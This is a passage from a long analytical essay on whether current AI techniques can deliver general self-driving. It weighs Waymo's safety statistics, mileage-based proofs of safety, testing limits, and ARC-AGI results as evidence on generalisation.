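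P(next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁/N

To see why, we can remove each event from the log in turn and check whether another of its kind remains. If none does, the event would have surprised someone who knew only the others. This happens for exactly the N₁ events whose kind appears once, so the share of surprises is N₁/N. That share is also a reasonable guess at the chance that the next event will be a surprise, provided it comes from the same roads in the same conditions.

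Suppose a test fleet logs 1,000 events that confused its software, and engineers sort them by kind and find 40 kinds that appear only once. The chance that the next confusing event is of a new kind is about 40/1,000, or 4%. If the fleet has one confusing event every 1,000 miles, it meets a new kind about every 25,000 miles. Now suppose the log doubles to 2,000 events and 60 kinds appear only once. The estimate drops only to 3%.

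How fast the estimate falls depends on how quickly frequency drops from common kinds of event to rare ones. If the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, the chance of a new kind falls roughly with the square root of the number of events, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many events.

The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the events, since they could count "debris in the road" as one kind or fifty. A log from Phoenix is also of little use for predicting what a car will encounter in its first winter in Denver. Waymo's public data cover crashes and miles but not confusing situations, so outsiders can't make this estimate for the cars now on the road.

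Most of the failures that outsiders know about look ordinary. Henry Liu, an engineer who runs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told the journalist David Zipper that in about 95% of the cases where an autonomous vehicle crashes or disengages, the situation is routine for a human driver (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). This was a spoken remark, so the number is only a rough guess, but it fits Waymo's trouble with floods, school buses, dark traffic lights and roadworks, all of which anyone could have listed in advance.

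Public roads probably do keep producing situations nobody has listed, but that doesn't explain the best-known failures. A sceptic can answer that a situation that is common for a person may be rare for a network, because its training didn't include this particular arrangement of cones and barriers. That is a better argument, but it means the problem is how the software learns rather than the variety of the roads.

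### The cost of each nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In his October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy said every further nine takes about the same work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is therefore only the first of many steps. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there, but he wasn't sure.

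Karpathy meant this as a reason for patience, and it explains well why impressive demonstrations came so long before any service. But needing the same amount of work for each nine is hopeful, because each equal block of work removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. In the square-root example above, each nine would instead need a hundred times as many events as the one before. The work per nine could then stay constant only if engineers kept finding ways to learn more from each event, for instance with larger networks or better simulators.

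By one measure, human drivers have nearly eight nines of reliability. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each road death, so the chance of driving a mile without a death is about 99.999999%. A car that needs someone to take over every 1,000 miles has three nines per mile. At Karpathy's pace, adding the other five nines would take eight to thirteen years.

That calculation is very rough. Karpathy never said what his nines measured, and most takeovers don't prevent a death, so the real gap may be smaller than five nines. The later nines may also take more work than the earlier ones. Still, his account supports sceptics' doubts about the next five years much more than their doubts about the period up to 2046.

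### Stopping as an answer to the unknown

A car can respond safely to a situation it doesn't recognise. If something solid is lying in the lane, the car can brake without knowing whether it is a mattress, an awning or a dead deer. The same response works for thousands of kinds of object, so the car is much more likely to meet a kind it has never seen than to crash. This is the best reply to the heavy-tail argument, and driverless taxis rely heavily on such general responses.

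However, it depends on the software detecting that something is wrong and the car having somewhere safe to stop. The software may miss the problem if a network classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence. A freeway lane, a railway crossing, the exit of a fire station and a road with rising water are all bad places to stop, and in such places a car may have to interpret the situation well enough to keep moving. Pulling over can also be dangerous, and Cruise's car in San Francisco did its worst harm while doing so.

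A cautious car can also cause trouble without touching anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway and tried to drive around a Waymo car. The SUV hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers would exclude a crash like this because it covers only surface streets. It also excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This is reasonable, since police databases don't count untouched vehicles either, but it means that neither set of figures includes all the harm caused by awkward stops.

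The reason for a stop can be hard to establish afterwards. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into the back of an empty, stationary Waymo car. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that both human drivers complained that the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason, while the company said it had yielded to a pedestrian waiting to cross. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

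On city streets, though, stopping doesn't seem to have made these cars more dangerous to follow than other cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that 82 of the 186 crashes Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October happened while its car was stopped. But cars driven by people also get hit while stopped. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended cars driven by people. The study doesn't cover freeways, where an unexpected stop is most dangerous.

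### How many miles would prove it

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Even a dangerous fleet could do this by luck, so the record is evidence of safety only if n is large enough to make luck a poor explanation.

If the true death rate is R per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − R, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − R)ⁿ. When R is tiny, this is almost exactly e⁻ᴿⁿ. To be confident to a level C that the true rate is below R, n must be large enough that a fleet with rate R would have had a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C:

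e⁻ᴿⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = −ln(1 − C)/R

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. This calculation did a lot to persuade people that test driving could never prove a car safe before it went on sale.

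### Waymo's miles and the fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's figure of 275 million. For many of those miles, the car had no passenger either. The total equals the sum of the miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, so it seems to leave out newer cities such as Dallas. The full total may already have passed RAND's figure.

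But the formula applies only if nobody has died, and three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo stopped in traffic in San Francisco, in a multi-vehicle crash that killed one person. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian, who fell into the opposite lane and struck the side of a Waymo. The company said its car had already detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

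The Los Angeles Times concluded that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes. The Dallas crash happened after June, so two fatal crashes occurred during the 271.3 million miles. If both count, the same method requires about 578 million miles instead of 275 million, because the fleet must drive far enough that two or fewer fatal crashes would be unlikely at the human rate.

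If both crashes are left out because Waymo's cars didn't cause them, the human rate should also leave out deaths in crashes that the human driver didn't cause. The 1.09 figure includes every death on the road, whoever was at fault. Leaving out only Waymo's crashes would give it a clean record, and 271.3 million miles would then give a confidence of just under 95%. If applying the same rule to human drivers halved their rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

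Critics have made the opposite mistake. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles was a worse rate than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles. Waymo has since more than doubled its mileage without another fatal crash in the areas counted, which brings its rate to one every 136 million miles. Two crashes are too few for either figure to mean much. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.09 and 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate is well inside that range.

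Raifman's division also puts driverless cars at a disadvantage. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had a crash after 100. National death rates are of the first kind, measured over all traffic, while a count of crashes involving Waymo gives a rate of the second kind, measured per vehicle. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. However, the national death rate includes fast rural roads, where Waymo has hardly driven, and this makes Waymo's record look better than it should.

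Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Koopman thinks about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison. Waymo has been adding roughly 50 million a quarter, and at that rate it would reach 2 billion in early 2035, or sooner if it keeps growing. RAND's calculation, a serious obstacle for a company with a hundred test cars, is much less of one for a company with thousands of taxis and twenty years to drive them.

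### Whether new software resets the count

Waymo changes its software often, so its cars now run on a very different system from the one that drove the first million miles. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Liu also doubted whether it was fair to combine the records of several versions. The worry is realistic, since the school bus failures began with an update that Waymo had intended as an improvement.

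The company combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It says that splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' systems when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Recent versions also account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so quickly. These are good reasons to pool the data when measuring how safe the service has been so far, but they don't show that next month's software will be as safe.

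If the mile count did restart with every software version, proving the cars safe in terms of deaths would be practically impossible. Waymo would need more than sixteen months to collect 275 million miles, and it couldn't change its software during that time, even to fix known faults.

Injuries are common enough that a company can use them to check a new version much sooner. Waymo's cars cover nearly 4 million miles a week. By the company's benchmark, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with injuries over that distance, and Waymo's cars have fewer than three. An update that made the cars as bad as human drivers would be obvious within a couple of weeks, but a slight increase in the risk of a rare but deadly crash would not be obvious that soon.

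### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own study compares its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The figures for Waymo's cars come from the crash reports that federal rules require and the driverless miles Waymo records. The human figures come from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. The study then adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each county Waymo's taxis drive, since dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It counts every crash of the chosen severity, whoever caused it.

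The results through June 2026 look very good. The expected numbers below are for average human drivers over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury reported | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
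| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts alone and treat the human figures as exact, so they account for chance variation in small counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. There were only three serious crashes, and two of them were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Zipper objects to combining deaths with serious injuries because serious injuries are more likely to be missing from the data and, unlike deaths, don't appear in the federal government's quarterly safety updates. Waymo combines them because a count of serious injuries alone could make a system look safe even if it killed people.

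Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and show almost the same improvement.

Waymo's cars show the largest reduction in injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15, compared with 404 expected. The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. This pattern makes sense if the cars rarely hit anything but can't always keep other drivers from hitting them.

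### What independent researchers make of it

Liu complained in January 2026 that he had not seen an unbiased analysis. The IIHS study, published in July, partly meets his objection. Teoh and colleagues started with the crash reports that companies sent to the government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents away from public roads, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier hitting a car. The remaining 736 crashes included many tiny bumps that a human driver would never have reported.

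Three researchers therefore read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for only 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

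The judgement was subjective, the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed, and the mileage still came from Waymo. The results also varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Another likely reason is that the study compared Waymo's taxis, which spent most of their time on busy streets, with drivers across the whole urban area, and didn't adjust for the difference.

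Koopman points out that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half their miles in California, when nobody inside can be hurt. He would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if both drove equally well. This probably explains some of the fall in injuries. But it can't explain the much lower numbers of injured pedestrians and cyclists, or the fall in airbag deployments, since airbags go off in empty cars too.

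Newer cars might also explain some of the difference, since they have better brakes and more safety equipment than the average car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury.

Some objections are harder to answer. Liu says that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and the company's data include no significant snowfall and too few freeway miles to analyse. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that companies should also disclose how much "human babysitting" their cars receive. The figures measure the safety of the whole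 service, including its remote staff and Waymo's decisions about when to keep the cars off the road.

The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including drunk, exhausted and distracted ones. General self-driving requires doing what a competent person can do, which is a higher standard. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but only in simulated conflicts, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

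Even with these reservations, Waymo's cars are very likely safer than average drivers on the city streets where they operate. The reductions are large, and two quite different methods agree that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. This counts against the strong version of the claim that testing can't show these systems to be safe, although collecting the evidence took several years of carrying passengers on public roads, and it covers only a limited operating domain.

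### Testing without a map of the possibilities

Sifakis thinks evidence of this kind will never be good enough, because testing a network can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none. The same is true of ordinary software, but its engineers have coverage criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the tests have exercised every important part. They can check that each line of code has run at least once and that each decision has gone both ways. These checks don't carry over to a trained network, because no individual setting in it corresponds to a rule, such as one about roundabouts.

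Engineers can try to design tests that cover the possible driving situations instead of the software. The tests would have to include every road layout, such as a roundabout or a freeway ramp, with every combination of traffic, speed and weather. The number of combinations is enormous, and Sifakis says there are no criteria for choosing among them. He sees no technical value in the billions of simulated miles that companies advertise unless they can explain how those miles correspond to real ones. An engineer would learn very little about driving in a snowstorm from a billion simulated miles in light traffic and sunshine.

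Testing only the hardest cases is a common shortcut, but a car that handles those may still fail in easier ones. Sifakis cites experiments in which simulated driving systems got through a difficult scene, then failed after the researchers removed some of the other vehicles or increased the distances between them. If this is widespread, passing even a very demanding test is little evidence that a car can handle ordinary driving. These failures also fit Liu's remark that most failures happen in situations people find routine.

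Sifakis's claim that no coverage criteria exist for neural networks is slightly too strong, because researchers have proposed some. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues suggested measuring the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. But Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that tests with higher coverage by this measure often revealed fewer faults. Sifakis is right that networks still have no working equivalent of the traditional criteria for code.

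Waymo's alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, supported by tests and analysis. As part of this work, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had created the danger, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are much more informative than a count of simulated miles, but they cover only situations in which people failed. They can't show how often the software would fail where people don't, and the cases of school buses and coned-off lanes suggest that such situations are its main weakness.

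### One failure in 3 billion miles

For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ an hour, or one failure in 100 million hours, and he considers this impossible with today's AI components. At 30 mph, 100 million hours is 3 billion miles. If each failure killed one person, the death rate per mile would be about 1/33 of RAND's figure for human drivers. Sifakis doesn't say a failure has to be fatal, so his standard may be even stricter.

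Proving such a rate by driving would take unreasonably long. The formula requires about 9 billion miles without a failure, which would take Waymo 45 years at its present pace, and far longer if each update reset the count.

The demand resembles those in aviation, where regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts, rather than flying for a billion hours to measure it. If two flight computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can't assume the same independence for a driving system's separate camera and lidar networks, because both may have learned from the same recordings and may misread the same unusual roadworks.

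There are decent arguments for holding driverless cars to something like the aviation standard. A bad software update can reach thousands of cars in a few days, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people nearby. Passengers also have no way to judge or correct the driving. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, which would result in about 35,000 deaths at RAND's rate and about 1,100 at Sifakis's.

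Sifakis also answers the complaint that nobody asks new human drivers for such proof. He says a short driving test is enough for people because examiners can assume that a candidate understands the world, the traffic rules and what other drivers intend. They can't assume this of a machine just because it behaved correctly during the test. That is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine, but not to demand that it crash 33 times less often.

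The right standard for judging what current techniques can do by 2046 is still the competent driver, who fails far more often than once in 3 billion miles. A car that matched a careful, sober driver on every road would refute the sceptic even if it fell far short of Sifakis's standard and regulators refused to license it. The harder test would be the roads and weather that Waymo's figures leave out, where the software would have to handle any new kind of situation using what it learned elsewhere.

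## Whether systems that learn from data can handle the unfamiliar

The sceptic's third premise is that systems that learn from data fail in unfamiliar situations. Engineers call the underlying problem distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use. Suppose a network is trained on recordings of driving in Phoenix to keep its lane. Nearly all the recordings show painted lines, so the network could do well just by staying between them. In a Denver snowstorm, snow hides the lines, and drivers follow the ruts left by the cars ahead. A network that relied on the lines may then steer badly.

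Language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text, have the same weakness. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. OpenAI's later o1 model, trained to reason at length before answering, scored much higher but still did best when the answer was an ordinary sentence.

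People also have trouble with unfamiliar situations, as many British drivers do when they first drive in France, but they usually adjust quickly. The question is whether AI systems can adjust about as well.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

The easiest unfamiliar cases fall between cases the system already knows, and handling them is called interpolation. A network that has seen cyclists at 10 and 15 mph, for example, will probably cope with one at 12. Recombination is harder because familiar parts appear in a new arrangement, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder past roadworks in the rain. Learning a new rule from a few examples is harder still. If police reverse a one-way street after a football match, a driver who sees an officer wave two cars through the "wrong" way can work out that the rule has changed and will probably change back.

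Nobody seriously doubts that networks can interpolate. The dispute is about recombination and new rules, which are hard to tell apart. For example, the driver outside the stadium already knows about directions, permission and police officers, and combines them in a new way. A sceptic might ask for a rule with no familiar parts, but people may not be able to learn such a rule either.

### What the sceptics expect

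In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his argument from a 2016 interview that the reliability of machine learning depends on how similar a new situation is to the training data. A car that does well among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might therefore do badly in New York. People can fall back on common sense, so someone who knows little about parades will still see the crowd and wait. In 2023, just after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco, Marcus conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but he thought cars would always encounter something new.

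If Marcus is right, performance should fall as situations become less like the training data, and more data should only delay the failures. Good results on tests that are genuinely unlike the training data would count against his argument. His remark that there is always something new is much harder to test, because people also make mistakes when they face something new.

Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, made a similar argument in an interview with Ross in about 2020 (*The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*). A driver expects a mother holding a child's hand to wait at a red light, but is less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. Pratt said that a network could learn this difference from suitable data, but only if engineers knew to supply it. That was a good objection to the driving networks of the time, but it is weaker now because language models have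 learned a lot about mothers and teenagers from text that nobody selected for driving. Pratt also said there was nothing to show that the problem couldn't be solved.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, focuses more on how people learn. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that a person can learn to drive in about twenty hours, whereas driving systems need vast numbers of recordings. They attribute this to people already knowing how the world works. Mostly by watching, babies learn within months that hidden objects still exist, and later that unsupported objects fall. A learner driver therefore doesn't need to crash to know what a crash is like.

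LeCun wants machines to learn a world model in much the same way, and then to plan with it. In outline, the model is a function f that predicts what happens next:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, z)

Here sₜ is the state of the surroundings at time t, aₜ is the action the machine takes, and z stands for information unavailable to the machine, such as whether an oncoming van is about to turn. The machine generates several possible sequences of actions, uses f to predict the result of each, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. A collision would have a very high cost.

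LeCun's design includes the unknown z because a network trained to give a single prediction tends to average the possibilities. If the van may turn or go straight on, the average puts it halfway between the two paths, where it will almost certainly never be. With z, the design can predict several outcomes. It also predicts only the features that matter for the decision, ignoring details such as how the leaves on a tree move. The proposal goes further than Waymo's prediction and planning software because one general model, learned mostly by observation, would serve for driving and everything else.

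The twenty hours are a slightly unfair comparison, because a learner driver has already spent at least sixteen years seeing and moving around the world. A fairer measure is how much extra data an already trained system needs. Wayve used about 500 hours of American driving to get its British-trained software to drive as well in America as it did in Britain. That is still 25 times the twenty hours, and most British drivers could adapt to American roads in a day or two, so LeCun has a point about efficiency.

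Dawid and LeCun also said that the language models of 2023 could give an illusion of reasoning but couldn't reason or plan. Their view implies that such models will stay inefficient and brittle until engineers give them a proper world model. A language model without one would count against this view if it learned how an unfamiliar setting works and reached a goal there with no more trial and error than a person needs.

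Sifakis agrees that machines need to predict but thinks prediction isn't enough, because a world model that predicts the results of an action still can't decide between conflicting goals or values. Waymo's school bus failures fit this view rather well, since the cars detected the buses but prioritized the wrong goal. In December 2025 he said in *Turing Award winner* (Li, Cheng and Zheng, 2025) that AI couldn't truly compete with people without common-sense knowledge. His preference for hybrids over scaling up implies that larger networks alone will keep failing at reasoning and that hybrids will do better. A network that reasoned reliably without symbolic machinery designed by engineers would be evidence against that prediction.

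### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known test of learning new rules is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles now run by the ARC Prize Foundation. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed the first set to be easy for people and hard for machines, and published it in 2019. The puzzles avoid language and specialist facts and rely only on "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which nearly everybody picks up in early childhood.

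In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, for example, a key in the corner might pair a shape with one hole with red and a shape with two holes with blue. The rest of the grid contains grey shapes of different sizes, and the solver has to infer that the number of holes determines each shape's colour, then colour them accordingly.

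*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder second version in March 2025, after checking that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC Prize (2025) reported that plain language models scored 0% on the new version and that reasoning systems scored below 10%.

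The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. In one maze-like game, the player must discover how to move, what the guards do, how combat works and how the patrols travel. Later levels add to what earlier ones taught. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a score based on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people, so that a system can't do well by trying everything.

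For each level, the credit is:

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score close to zero can therefore include some levels that the system did finish, slowly.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
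|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, common software | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, common software | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, common software | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, common software | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
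| ARC-AGI-3, common software | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's context management | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's context management | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The December figure is from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the results the foundation announced that month. Most of the other recent scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*. The foundation often says that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% under the formula used for AI.

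A fast rise in scores doesn't by itself show that the models learned new rules. They might have been trained on similar puzzles, or the software around them might account for much of the improvement.

### Whether the models really generalise

In April 2026, when the best models still scored below 1%, Chollet, one of the people who run the test, said that a rapid improvement would be real progress towards general AI, according to Semafor. His statement is more credible because he made it before the improvement came, and after years of arguing that larger models alone didn't amount to intelligence.

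The foundation had also expected people to go on needing fewer actions than machines. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions for each level as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using OpenAI's context management, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The games used for scoring were not public, so unless the solutions leaked, Astra can't have memorised them. It evidently worked out most of the mechanics with very little trial and error.

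In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, using a compact notation that it made up as it played. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it worked out equations for reflections in one game, according to The Decoder. Notes like these are hard to explain as recall of a memorised answer.

### Practice on similar puzzles

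A company can write thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them by trial and error. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this training Astra had. If it had a lot, the hidden games were new to it only as a new crossword is new to an experienced solver, and its success was closer to recombining what it had already learned than to learning new rules.

Some evidence suggests that practice mattered in the earlier versions of the ARC benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that reasoning systems depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had created new ways for a benchmark to become contaminated. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model had apparently seen a lot of ARC material, because its reasoning used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned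 it.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on the puzzles, including the worked examples of the test puzzles, with no books or internet text. Each puzzle has its own rule, but according to Vakde, every concept needed for the test also appears in the training set. The network scored 44% on the first version of ARC-AGI and only 7% on the second. This is what one would expect of a system that was recombining familiar concepts and struggled when the puzzles combined them in more complicated ways.

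High scores on one version of ARC-AGI have also been a poor guide to scores on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively. The scoring formula exaggerates these gaps, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 test memory and exploration as well as reasoning. Even so, a person who could solve four fifths of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 would be unlikely to fail almost completely at a simple game.

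The best models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at release, although people could solve both without special training. Models caught up in a little over a year on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, and a sceptic can argue that this gave them enough time to practise. But the foundation deliberately chose puzzles that the models of the day couldn't do, so low scores at release were guaranteed and don't show how the models would have done on new tasks picked at random.

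Faisal says the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Its first scores should help a little with this question, because they will come before companies can train on its format. However, it will test whether systems can invent new ideas, which is a different skill from working out somebody else's rules.

Practice probably explains much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 and some of it on ARC-AGI-3. It is less convincing as a full explanation of Astra's results, because learning from many practice games how to explore well is itself a kind of general skill. A human driver who had practised in many odd places would also be better prepared for the next one.

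### Help from the surrounding software

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that describes the screen to the model and passes its moves back to the game. The common harness is simple and treats every company's models the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complained that this harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it lost the oldest part of this record once the record grew too long.

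OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it used a standard setup to compare companies fairly. It now publishes both kinds of result.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the software around the model mattered more than the reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's context management with its reasoning setting turned off, but 62.7% on the common harness with maximum reasoning. Other companies' models have similar gaps. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with Google's software and 49.8% without it.

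The headline goes too far, however. OpenAI's software lets a model keep its earlier reasoning and contains no hints about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in July and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so most of the later improvement probably came from the model rather than the software. It also isn't obvious that a test should discard a model's reasoning after every move, since the human players could remember theirs. The common harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher scores are more relevant to what the techniques can do, because engineers would use the best available memory in any real system.

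### What the results mean for "current techniques"

The harness, the notes and any tools the model uses all count as current techniques on the broad reading, which makes the sceptic's position harder to defend than it was in 2022. A sceptic who meant only that larger networks wouldn't be enough can still claim to be right, because later progress also depended on new methods. ARC Prize (2025) ranks the arrival of reasoning systems with the invention of language models, and credits much of the next year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a draft answer.

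Some small systems support the same conclusion, and good methods evidently made up for much of what they lacked in size. An Austrian group won the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, using open-source AI with no internet connection, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. In the summer, a small language model that played by writing and running Python programs won an early prize for ARC-AGI-3.

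Sifakis could fairly see some of this as support for his own position. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote search programs, planners, a model of each game's rules and a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is much like the hybrid of networks and symbols that he recommends, except that the network built the symbolic part itself. That weakens the claim that someone must first find a new principle for joining the two.

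The evidence weakens LeCun's position more. A language model without the architecture he proposed built a working model of each unfamiliar game and used it to plan, taking fewer actions than most people. But the games are small and have exact rules, so he can still argue that text is a poor way to learn about braking distances or how a toddler behaves near a kerb.

The puzzle scores don't measure whether the learning lasts. Astra stores what it learns about a game in its notes, and its network doesn't change. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that current networks can't really add to what they know, because training them on a new task destroys what they learned from the old ones. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new, but Erden thinks this will become impractical as the examples accumulate.

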